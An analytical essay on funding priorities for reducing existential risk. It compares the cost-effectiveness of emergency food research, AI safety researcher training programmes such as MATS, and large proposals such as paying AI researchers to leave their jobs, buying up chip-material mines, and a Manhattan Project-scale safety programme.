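Denkenberger took the shares in his column from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Sandberg supplied his own figures without seeing Denkenberger's.

On Sandberg's averages, the research prevents the loss of about 0.53% of the future's value, or 53 basis points, at roughly $760,000 per basis point. Nearly all of the prevented loss is from nuclear war. On Denkenberger's averages, it prevents about 151 basis points of loss from war and 234 from smaller food shortfalls, at roughly $210,000 per basis point. These prices are about a hundredth of the lowest prices for respirators. But a basis point here means 0.01% of the future's value lost for any reason, including cases where humanity survives with worse values or under a global dictatorship. A count of extinction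 risk would leave those cases out.

The AI side of the comparison came from an older model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model uses a probability of about 5% that AI destroys humanity's future within a century. It assumes that about 500 safety researchers will be at work by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and brings others into the field, so each recruit adds 2.3 researchers in total. With these average values, one recruit reduces the risk by about a tenth of a basis point, at $57 million per basis point.

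To allow for uncertainty, Denkenberger and colleagues ran the models up to 32,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. They compared food research with AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion, since donors had already pledged more than $1 billion.

| Money for food research | Denkenberger: multiple of AI safety | Chance food is better | Sandberg: multiple of AI safety | Chance food is better |
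|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 or 4 | 93% |

The multiples fall so steeply because the models assume logarithmic returns, under which the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Donors and volunteers had put in less than $1 million by then. At $10 million, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much as at $1 million.

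The multiples also depend heavily on how they are calculated. Dividing the average prices above would make food research about 270 or 75 times as good as AI safety over the whole programme, not 20 or 10. This is probably because the AI model divides by the number of future researchers, which can be very small in a few runs. Those runs make each researcher look enormously productive and raise the AI average. Denkenberger and colleagues thought the probabilities were more robust than the multiples.

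### What the comparison leaves out

Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, reviewed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal. He thought the paper should have compared food research with doing nothing. Because it used AI safety as the comparison, a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and readers could not tell whether this had happened. GiveWell had a similar problem when it used GiveDirectly's programme as its unit.

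The authors replied that they chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they would also have used Open Philanthropy's last dollar if the figure had been available. They put food research at 500 basis points per $1 billion, about 10,000 times as good as Cotra's deliberately low estimate for pathogen research. But the median in the same reply works out at 2,000 basis points per $1 billion, or 40,000 times Cotra's estimate.

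Bates also objected to the inputs, calling it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million of research could prevent roughly 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. That sum excludes the cost of building the food plants after the war, and the model seems to assume that distribution networks survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

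They had tested their result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety beat the next dollar of food research only after they did this to three inputs in Denkenberger's model, or five in Sandberg's. The test depends on the ranges being right, though, and an outsider soon proposed a figure well below one of those ranges.

### An outside estimate of the pilots

Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, which Marie Buhl wrote in 2022, estimates the value of testing these foods. She spent about ten hours on it, then another five to ten after hearing from ALLFED. Her programme is a series of increasingly large pilots costing $10 million to $100 million in total. She favoured greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves, which are all fairly simple to produce.

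Buhl put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 18 basis points. She guessed that the pilots had a 15–60% chance of leaving governments or philanthropists with strong food plans, and that such plans would remove 5–30% of the risk after a nuclear winter. She estimated a cost of $260 million per basis point of risk removed, with a rough range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. This met her team's looser threshold of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million. An affordable high-grade respirator, which she had assessed earlier by a similar method, looked about ten times more cost-effective.

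Her inputs may support a lower price than $260 million. Taking the middle of each range, the pilots remove about 1.2 basis points of risk for $55 million, or $47 million per basis point. Buhl's software calculates a price in each run and then averages the prices, so runs in which the pilots achieve almost nothing raise the average a lot. A donor who wants to remove as much expected risk as possible should instead divide the average cost by the average reduction. This difference in method could account for much of the gap between $47 million and $260 million, and correcting it would be enough for the programme to meet the stricter bar.

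Buhl estimated that ALLFED was about 100 times as optimistic as she was. They disagree mainly about what happens after a nuclear war. She put the chance that a full-scale war leads to existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%, while Sandberg's range for the share of the future lost is 5–10%. If his average of 7% is replaced with 1% and nothing else changes, the 100 millionth dollar spent on emergency food research does about half as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. Buhl was thinking mostly about famine, and suspected that ALLFED's respondents had considered every effect of the war. No modern civilisation has had to recover from a nuclear winter, so there is little evidence for either range.

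### Is the next donation better or worse than the programme?

*Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks wealthy donors by the estimated good their donations do. Most of the estimates come from language models. In July 2026, Denkenberger asked the site's creator to assess ALLFED separately. The resulting estimate was $780 million per basis point, triple Buhl's $260 million. The justification given for the increase was that she had worked quickly and had modelled a hypothetical large project instead of a donation someone could make today. Impact List's figure for AI safety was $120 million per basis point.

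In the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger argued that the adjustment was in the wrong direction. It assumed that ALLFED's next dollar would do a third as much good as Buhl's average dollar, but he argued that it should do more good than the average because ALLFED has received little money. He added that ALLFED now concentrates on much cheaper pilots with similar impact, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

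Who is right depends on how research turns into government plans. Suppose officials will act only after a $50 million demonstration. An $80,000 donation pays for a small part of it, which is worthless unless others fund the rest. If there is a one in three chance that they will, each donated dollar does a third as much good as the average dollar, as Impact List assumed. But suppose a $200,000 trial can achieve 1% of what the $50 million would. It costs 0.4% as much, so it does 2.5 times as much good per dollar.

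Bates had raised the first possibility in his review, writing that if the money buys an invention, every dollar before the last is worth nothing. The authors answered that early research is cheap and makes success more likely. That seems right for a study of which foods officials should try first, and ALLFED was seeking $30,000 to $80,000 for projects of about that size. It is less clearly right for a pilot meant to convince a government. Buhl made her estimate hastily, which is a reason to trust it less but does not show that it was too favourable.

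Denkenberger also found that the language models gave opposite arguments for the two time frames. They marked down pilots on benefits this century because only policy work had a detailed evaluation, but marked down ALLFED's other work on the long-term future because only pilots had one.

### Governments and a moving yardstick

Every estimate of the value of emergency food research assumes that somebody in power will use it. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, by the research group CEARCH, recommends spending the next dollar on policy advocacy, because new foods would have limited effect without a coordinated government response. A reply to the report objects that CEARCH undervalued research by treating it all as pilot schemes. Research and advocacy probably depend on each other, since advocates need something to recommend. Anyone making a new estimate should ask officials what evidence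 would make them adopt a food plan, and whether they would still follow it if neighbouring countries had stopped exporting food.

A food plan could also do harm if it made leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues allow for this by cutting the benefit by 4% in one model and 0.4% in the other. They base these figures on the late Cold War, when arsenals shrank by about 20% after scientists warned of nuclear winter. This is weak support for such small numbers, because it is only one case and the decline had many other causes.

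The AI side of the comparison needs more work. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, an earlier version of the analysis, already used an AI model from older work, and the 2022 paper's example of recent progress is GPT-3. Denkenberger acknowledged in 2026 that people now expect advanced AI much sooner and that AI safety will receive far more than $3 billion. He thought these changes, together with a higher yearly risk of nuclear war, had left the comparison roughly unchanged.

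Higher spending on AI safety and the early arrival of advanced AI could cancel out in this comparison, but each has a large effect. If total AI safety spending reaches $12 billion, logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth a quarter as much, so food research looks four times better by comparison. If advanced AI makes food research irrelevant in five years, either by solving the problem or by ending humanity, it keeps a little over a quarter of its benefit in Denkenberger's model and about a tenth in Sandberg's. The 100 millionth dollar for food research would then be less than twice as good as AI safety in Denkenberger's model and less than half as good in Sandberg's. A full update would also need new figures for the number of safety researchers, what their work achieves, and how much risk remains for them to reduce.

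The multiples of 400 and 100 for the next food dollar are also out of date. The EA Forum's *ALLFED* page lists nearly $1.3 million from one funder by June 2022, and Buhl mentions about $3 million from Open Philanthropy for a team at Penn State University. With at least $4 million spent, the same models would give multiples of roughly 100 and 25.

Even a favourable update would not make food research a fallback, because it needs too little money. The whole programme costs about $100 million. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues propose spending about $40 million more to prepare for a collapse of electricity and industry. They estimate a 50–88% chance that this money would do more good than AI safety work. A funder with $300 million a year could pay for both in less than six months.

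## Training AI safety researchers: a proposed working baseline

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether emergency food research was a better use of money than AI safety work. NunoSempere suggests making the same comparison for every project that aims to reduce existential risk. If a project does less good per dollar than paying a few talented people to do technical AI safety research, a donor might as well pay for the research. Technical research, as opposed to work on laws and policy, is meant to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. NunoSempere's example is MATS, a fellowship in which new researchers work with an experienced mentor for about three months.

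NunoSempere's baseline is the middle of three bars he suggests, between a price that any funder should accept eagerly and one that none should exceed. He does not present it as another GiveDirectly. He calls the research "robust" only in the sense that it probably doesn't increase the risk, and he does not assume that its returns hold up as well as those of cash.

### What the whole field has achieved

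To estimate what one researcher achieves, NunoSempere would have had to multiply several small probabilities, such as the chance that the researcher's approach is sound and the chance that it then averts a catastrophe. He found the result too small to picture, so he started with the whole AI safety field and asked how much risk it had removed and what it had cost. The ranges below are his. The middle values are geometric midpoints, calculated by multiplying the two ends of each range and taking the square root.

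| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the field | 0.01–2% (1–200 basis points) | 14 basis points |
| People in the field | 300–10,000 | 1,700 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000–$150,000 | $100,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3–7 | 4.6 |

On the middle values, 1,700 people have worked for 4.6 years each, or 7,820 person-years in total, at a cost of $782 million. If that removed 14 basis points of risk, each basis point took about 560 person-years and cost $56 million. The older AI model in the food comparison gave almost the same figure, $57 million, probably by coincidence.

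The price could range from about $315,000 per basis point, with every input at its most favourable, to $10.5 billion, with every input at its least favourable. The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so NunoSempere's simulation gives a narrower range, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million.

Most of that range comes from the first input, for which he had no data. He thought the field's effect was "not completely insignificant", which gave him the lower limit. He was sure the effect was less than 5%, so he chose 2% as a reasonable upper limit.

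Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, made a similar calculation in 2023, in a reply to CEvans under Eevee's question about charity evaluators. He guessed that the field had put in 3,000 years of work and solved 1% of the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that a full solution would be half of what humanity needed to survive. That gives 50 basis points, or 60 years of work per basis point. At $100,000 a year, each basis point costs $6 million, about a ninth of the midpoint above.

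Larsen called his estimate "terrible" but better than nothing, and thought ten hours of work could narrow it a lot. CEvans doubted this because it was unclear what "half of what is necessary" meant. The phrase could mean that a solution would halve the risk, or that it would be half of the work needed to remove the risk and might achieve very little until somebody did the other half. Larsen also assumed that 1% of a solution brings 1% of the benefit, which isn't necessarily true.

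SoGive, which commissioned NunoSempere's work, added a note saying it suspected that the field had removed more risk than he thought, with fewer people working for much less time, but that each person cost more. The first three differences would lower the price, and the last would raise it. If the field removed twice as much risk with half the people and half the years, at one and a half times the yearly cost per person, the midpoint would fall from $56 million to about $10 million.

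The size of the field is the easiest input to update. About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. Using 1,100 people instead of 1,700 lowers the midpoint to $36 million. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects another 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. If most of them stay, the field will roughly triple and its average length of service could fall below three years, as SoGive suspected. These figures do not measure how much risk the field has removed.

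All these prices are averages over everything the field has ever spent, but a new donor needs the price of the next basis point. If returns are logarithmic, as Denkenberger and colleagues assumed, and the field's first $1 million is the starting point, then after $782 million the next dollar does only about a seventh as much good as the average dollar so far. The midpoint rises to around $370 million. NunoSempere answers that MATS picks unusually able people, so it should do at least as well as the field's average. It would need to do about seven times as well to offset that decline.

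### Why the average price is $94 billion

NunoSempere's simulation has a median price of $27 million per basis point and a mean of about $94 billion. The mean is much higher because runs that remove almost no risk have enormous prices, as in Marie Buhl's model of emergency food pilots.

Suppose a field has spent $1 billion, and there is an even chance that it removed 50 basis points of risk or only a thousandth of one. The price per basis point is $20 million in the first case and $1 trillion in the second, so the average price is about $500 billion. But the field removed 25 basis points on average, and $1 billion for 25 basis points is $40 million each. The possibility of the second case makes the average price 12,500 times that figure, although it only halves the expected benefit.

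The $94 billion average isn't stable. NunoSempere says he often fits beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, to probabilities. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 0.01% and 2% has so much of the rest close to zero that the true average price is infinite. If he used one here, the $94 billion depends on how close to zero the lowest simulated probabilities happened to fall, and another simulation could give a very different number. The reported standard deviation of $70 trillion also suggests that a few runs supply nearly all of the total. The same distribution would explain why his median price is about half the $56 million midpoint, since the distribution's median is near 34 basis points instead of 14.

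A donor with $1 million to spend wants to know how much risk it will remove on average. NunoSempere also estimates this, at 0.136 basis points, or $7.4 million per basis point. His model therefore supports a bar of $7.4 million, $27 million or $94 billion per basis point, depending on what the funder averages. The lowest is the right one for reducing expected risk, provided the funder calculates the other project's price the same way. Buhl's $260 million was an average of prices, so a funder can't fairly compare it with either of NunoSempere's two lower figures.

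### What one more fellow costs

MATS can at least tell donors how much another fellow costs. Ryan Kidd, speaking for MATS when it was raising money for 2026, put the figure at $40,800. MATS was then supporting 100 fellows twice a year, and has since added a third round, according to its *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announcement. The cost per fellow may be rising. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered each fellow $12,000 of computing over 12 weeks, while the autumn program offered $8,000 a month, nearly twice as much per week.

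MATS had 446 alumni by then. Kidd reported that 80% of those who took part before 2025 were working on AI safety and 10% had founded organisations or teams in the field. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and also puts the share working on AI safety at about 80%. But Clay had to rely on people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to list it.

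If 80 of every 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, a donor still needs to know how many would have done so without the fellowship. The table uses the middle values from the field-wide model, in which about 122 careers of 4.6 years together remove one basis point of risk.

| Fellows per 100 who join the field only because of the programme | Training cost per extra researcher | Price per basis point, training only | Price per basis point, with salaries |
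|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $51,000 | $6 million | $62 million |
| 20 | $204,000 | $25 million | $81 million |
| 4 | $1.02 million | $124 million | $180 million |

Counting only the training cost makes sense if a new researcher's salary comes from money that would not otherwise have gone toward reducing existential risk. If it comes from a donor who would have paid for other safety work, that work is lost and should be counted too, so the last column is the better guide.

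Kidd says the main aim of MATS is to bring people into the field sooner, and that adding people who would never have joined is secondary. If 80 of every 100 fellows start a year earlier than they otherwise would and nothing else changes, the price is about $29 million for training alone, or $85 million with salaries. These figures exclude the research that fellows do during the programme.

### Applicants just above and below the line

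In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist then new to AI safety, searched what 17 training programmes had published for evidence on how many alumni would have joined the field anyway. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes, but none of the 17 had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Those that mentioned the question had asked their own participants.

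MATS published more about its results than most training programmes. In its 2024 survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. About 80 people responded, so that is around eight people. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS.

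She also points out that a programme adds a researcher only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. A 2025 MATS alumni survey gives reason to worry about this. Asked what had helped them, 32 alumni chose greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Greater skill makes someone a better researcher, but the other three may mainly help them get a job ahead of another applicant, although employers gain something from easier hiring.

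Counting research papers avoids relying on alumni's opinions, but the count depends on how long alumni have had to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 37 of 46 fellows in one group had published at least one paper since taking part. In a much later group, only 12 of 87 had, largely because they'd had about six months. A count also can't show which papers made AI safer, or which ones the fellows would have written anyway.

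Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it, as NunoSempere had suggested for fellowships. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants who scored 71 are probably about as able as those who scored 69. If many more of those admitted are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the likely reason. Researchers could check most applicants' jobs and papers online without a survey.

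The method depends on selection being imprecise near the cutoff, and it seems to be. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Success in a coding test helped applicants get in but did not predict those ratings.

At MATS, the useful cutoff is between the roughly 120 applicants who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and some 600 reached the final stage, where mentors made their choices. On the main research track, a score combining several skills decided who reached that stage. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* looked at the 14 lowest scorers among those who had reached it in the normal way, and found that no mentor had ranked any of them. Applicants just above the score cutoff were therefore hardly more likely to become fellows than applicants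 just below it, so comparing those two groups would find no effect however good the programme was.

One round would be just large enough to detect a big effect at that line. By the usual statistical standards, comparing 120 people with 63 can distinguish 80% working in AI safety from 60%, the second row of the table above. Distinguishing 80% from 76%, the third row, would take about 21 rounds, or seven years at three a year. Pooling several programmes would be quicker, as Thomas-Walters suggests.

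Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Other rejected applicants presumably went to a different fellowship. A study comparing them with accepted applicants would therefore measure the effect of getting into MATS this time, which is smaller than the effect of having fellowships at all.

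Some supporters of these programmes think the comparison would miss their most important effects. A commenter with experience at ML4Good, a training camp, said that the camp was run mostly for the best three of its 15 participants, who often achieved more than the other 12 combined. Applicants at the cutoff are hardly ever among those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true of people looking for jobs, but it is less obvious for founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One such case, which no near-miss study would detect, could be worth more than all the marginal fellows together.

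Randomly choosing among the best applicants would avoid some of these problems. Kidd resisted the idea because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because he thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years. His objections carry some weight against a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, because that wouldn't change who gets in.

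The few existing evaluations are encouraging but do not settle the question. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton, 2024) tentatively concluded that creating researchers through one low-cost programme did slightly more good than funding typical AI safety projects, though this depended on how good the extra researchers were assumed to be. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues from surveys and interviews that past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS in detail several times, but it has not published the results. After Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good published its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it aimed to include a comparison group in its next round.

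A Dutch study outside AI safety shows why the comparison group is needed. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used a cutoff to compare young researchers who won a grant to work abroad with applicants who did not. Both groups were equally likely to stay in academia. A survey of the winners alone could have found that many stayed, and donors might have credited the grant.

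### Could the field have made things worse?

NunoSempere's model counts only the good that AI safety work has done. He admits that the work may also have done harm, mainly by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. People who cared more about their own gain than about the danger might then have invested in building it. He notes that the rationality community, a movement interested in clear reasoning and AI risk, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators.

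The possibility of harm affects the price far more than uncertainty about the size of the benefit. Suppose the field either lowered or raised the risk by 14 basis points. With a 25% chance of harm, the expected reduction is 7 basis points and the midpoint price doubles to $112 million. With a 40% chance, the price is $280 million. At 50%, spending more removes no risk on average, so there is no price. A project with a small but certain benefit, such as storing masks, could then beat AI safety work however large that work's possible benefits were.

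The first of NunoSempere's three replies is that a donor could fund only the work that seems least likely to do harm, such as interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI system. He concedes that even harmless research would still draw attention to AI as something worth taking seriously. It is also hard to know in advance which research is harmless. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit observed that people in the field still disagree about whether training AI on human feedback, which many safety researchers have worked on, made things better or worse.

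NunoSempere also suggests that a donor could accept some chance of harm and lower the estimate to allow for it. This is right in principle, but the donor would have to estimate the chance and size of the harm, and his model includes neither.

His remaining reply is that any harm from attention has already happened, because AI is now so well known that another hundred safety researchers will hardly make it more so. This is convincing as far as attention goes, and it supports leaving past harm out of the price, since a new donation does not repeat it.

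But people trained by these programmes can later take jobs making AI more powerful. If a programme adds 20 safety researchers and four engineers who do this, and each engineer raises the risk by as much as five safety researchers lower it, the programme has no overall effect on the risk. The 2025 alumni survey doesn't show how realistic this is. MATS counted at least 83% of respondents from each group as working at AI safety organisations and at least 50% as working at leading AI companies, so many people must be counted in both categories. Donors would need to know what alumni at those companies work on, and a near-miss study could record this as easily as who has a job in safety.

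### Using another funder as the baseline

NunoSempere had hoped to use the Long-Term Future Fund as the baseline before he settled on researchers, reasoning that a donor who cannot do better than a fund should give to it. He decided against it partly because its returns fall steeply. It also gives much of its money to technical AI safety, so he thought it simpler to estimate the value of that research directly. Because the fund spends only about an hour on each decision, he also expected an evaluator such as SoGive, which could spend much longer, to find better grants.

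The fund's value could vary a hundredfold between years, so a steady project might be ten times as good as the fund in one year and a tenth as good in another. This seems to be the weakest of his reasons, because a donor choosing in advance does not know which years will turn out well and can only use the average. The donor would also have to use the average for MATS if a few founders account for much of its value.

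Funders can also hinder each other when they use each other's choices as a guide. Suppose two funders can each pay for one project. Both think project A is best, but the first prefers B to C and the second prefers C to B. Whichever funder pays for A can't fund its second choice, so each has a reason to wait for the other to fund A. NunoSempere compares this to a game of chicken.

Two funders can also defer to each other and both reject a project in which neither has found a fault, because each takes the other's refusal as a sign that something is wrong. NunoSempere has the impression that this sometimes happens among start-up investors. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving avoided this when they assessed a sample of each other's grants, because each made its own estimates before they compared them. Existential-risk funders could do the same, but they would first need to publish their estimates,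 or at least exchange them.

### A baseline that one donor could use up

NunoSempere rejected the Long-Term Future Fund as a baseline because it was a "moving target", but he accepts that his own baseline moves too. He says that if another billionaire paid for all plausible technical safety research, funders would have to update the baseline or discard it.

A funder might not need to be a billionaire to fund this whole baseline. Training all 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 would cost about $102 million, if each cost as much as an extra MATS fellow. Paying the 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025 $100,000 each would cost another $110 million a year. A funder with $300 million a year could cover both with money left over. The real cost is probably higher, since AI companies pay well and research needs computing power, but it is still small for a baseline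 that is supposed to take any money other projects can't use well.

Programmes cannot easily grow by training more beginners, because there are too few people to teach them. Żurek found that the field already produces many junior researchers but lacks senior ones to supervise them, and that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Kidd agrees that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. MATS does not pay its mentors, and it accepted only 27% of mentor applicants in winter 2026, so paying them would not obviously produce more good ones. A donor might do better to fund programmes for experienced scientists or research managers, which Żurek still thinks would be valuable, but those people would cost more than $40,800 each to recruit.

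A small donor's gift to MATS may not fund an extra fellow, because Kidd describes the program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". If a donor gives $40,800 and Coefficient Giving responds by giving $40,800 less, MATS trains no one extra. The donation's effect then depends on what Coefficient Giving does with the money it saved, which could do more or less good than a fellowship. To find out, the donor would need to know the value of Coefficient Giving's last dollar, which Cotra set out to estimate in 2021.

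## Large coordinated AI safety efforts: room for billions, few ways to measure

One large donor could fund all of the AI safety researcher training that serves as a baseline. Two people who replied to Young in 2021 suggested ways to spend much more. Thomas Kwa suggested paying AI researchers to do "slightly useful" safety research, "or even nothing", so that they would stop making AI more powerful. He thought this could easily use the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Linchuan Zhang suggested buying and closing the mines that supply a scarce ingredient of AI chips. Governments could also fund a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

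Donors may soon need options this large. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

### Paying researchers to stop

Kwa's proposal would work mainly through delay. A donor would hire researchers away from their employers by matching their current pay. The employers couldn't fully replace them, so AI would improve more slowly, and safety researchers and governments would use the extra time to prepare. Any useful research the new hires did would be a bonus.

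Suppose the donor hires 5,000 researchers from the leading AI companies at $2 million a year each, or $10 billion a year in total. The $2 million is only a rough assumption, because much of their pay comes as shares and outsiders rarely know the full amount. To match Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, the hires would have to remove 100 basis points of risk every year. Over five years, that would add up to the entire 5% risk assumed in the older AI model that Denkenberger and colleagues used. If each researcher cost $5 million a year, they would have to remove 250 basis points a year.

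The companies will try to fill the empty posts. Suppose they employ 20,000 such researchers, and that each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more people to the work and leads companies to hire 1% fewer. When the donor takes 5,000 people, pay rises by 12.5%. That attracts 2,500 newcomers, so the companies end up with 17,500 researchers, only 2,500 fewer than before. The donor also has to pay the higher wage, which raises its bill to $11.25 billion.

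If progress depends only on the number of researchers, losing an eighth of them puts AI about 46 days behind schedule after a year. The true delay is probably shorter, because progress also depends on computing power, and the companies could spend the saved salaries on chips.

Nobody knows how much those 46 days are worth. If delaying AI by a year would cut existential risk from 10% to 9%, a 46-day delay would cut it by about 12.5 basis points. The hires' own research can be valued with the middle figures from NunoSempere's model of the field, in which $782 million removed 14 basis points of risk. The table assumes logarithmic returns to research, as before, and the same delay every year.

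| Year of the programme | Basis points removed by research | Basis points removed by delay | Cost per basis point | Cost per basis point if delay is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 12.5 | $620 million | $2 billion |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12.5 | $810 million | $8 billion |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | $870 million | $24 billion |

On these assumptions, the programme never comes near $100 million per basis point. But most of its value comes from the delay, so Kwa's "or even nothing" is more plausible than it sounds. If the delay has no value, the fifth year costs more per basis point than the $20 billion of Cotra's pathogen programme.

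Several things could make the delay worth little. If progress is delayed by 46 days a year, a rival country's researchers who start six months behind will catch up in about four years, and their speed will then determine how fast the field advances. If AI systems come to do most of the research, hiring researchers away will hardly slow it. The donor also can't choose who accepts. The researchers most willing to leave may be those who contribute least, or those who worry most about the risks, and losing the latter could make a company more reckless.

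The research might also replace work that companies would have done anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety until spending another dollar on it brings them no more profit than spending that dollar on making AI more capable. Someone who trains a company's models not to take harmful actions therefore adds roughly nothing, because the company would have paid someone else to do it. If the donor's 5,000 hires published better methods for this, companies could move their own safety staff to other work. The hires would do more good by working on problems that no company has a commercial reason to solve.

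The newcomers would also need supervision, and mentors are already scarce. The field had about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, so each would have to supervise eight of them.

Kwa noted that at larger sums the plan turns into buying start-ups. With the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, he wrote, a donor could buy significant stakes in companies such as Nvidia and Google, though this seemed to him "horrendously inefficient". Prices have since risen. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $140.2 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That values the whole company at about $540 billion.

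A buyer might want those shares for control, but the Foundation already has the sole right to appoint OpenAI's board. On paper, this charity could slow one of the leading AI companies without buying anything. In practice, the Foundation's board and the company's board have had the same members, so this is unlikely unless the company's leaders want it too.

### Buying the mines

Zhang called his idea "probably dumb" and highly doubted that it was the best use of money. The idea appealed because it seemed able to absorb far more money than donors in his circle had. He also thought it made more sense for people who consider AI much more important than every other risk.

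The donor would buy mines and close them, making the ingredient scarce and chips more expensive, so companies would train AI with less computing power. The weak point is that chip prices might barely rise. Suppose a $30,000 chip contains $10 worth of some rare metal, and closing mines makes the metal ten times as expensive. The chip would then cost $30,090, or 0.3% more, and no AI company would buy noticeably fewer. Makers of cheap electronics would give up the metal long before AI companies did, so the donor would raise the price of many other products before slowing AI at all.

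The donor would therefore need to control nearly all of the supply. The plan could absorb billions, but the money might achieve nothing before that point. But a tenfold price rise would make poorer deposits worth mining and encourage chipmakers to recycle the metal or find a substitute. Governments that regard chips as vital to national security would probably not let a charity close the mines.

### A Manhattan Project for safety

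The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, which is more than $30 billion in today's money. CERN spends a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year. At $100 million per basis point, a $30 billion safety programme would have to remove 300 basis points of risk.

If governments never agree to fund it, donors lose only what they spent on campaigning. Once the money is committed, the programme has to recruit enough good people, they have to find methods that work on AI systems stronger than any they can test, and companies everywhere have to use those methods. If each step has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeed, the programme works one time in eight. It would then have to reduce risk by 2,400 basis points when it works, which is more than the total risk on most estimates. With an 80% chance at each step, the required reduction falls to about 590 basis points,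 which is at least possible.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes such a programme look better than it is. The physicists had a single government waiting to use their work, and they confirmed that their bomb worked by setting one off in the desert in July 1945. A safety researcher whose method works on today's models can't test it on a model that nobody has built yet. CERN may be the better comparison, since it shows that many countries can pay for shared research for decades. But those countries have little to lose commercially when CERN publishes a result about particles.

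The closest thing to a CERN for AI safety is the Alignment Project, a much smaller fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. In its first round, it awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers include Canadian and Australian bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Coefficient Giving's grant to a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, was also $36 million.

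When the UK government announced the awards from the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. According to the project's web page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. At £1 million each, the size of the largest grants, $30 billion would pay for about 22,000 projects, all of which someone would have to find and evaluate.

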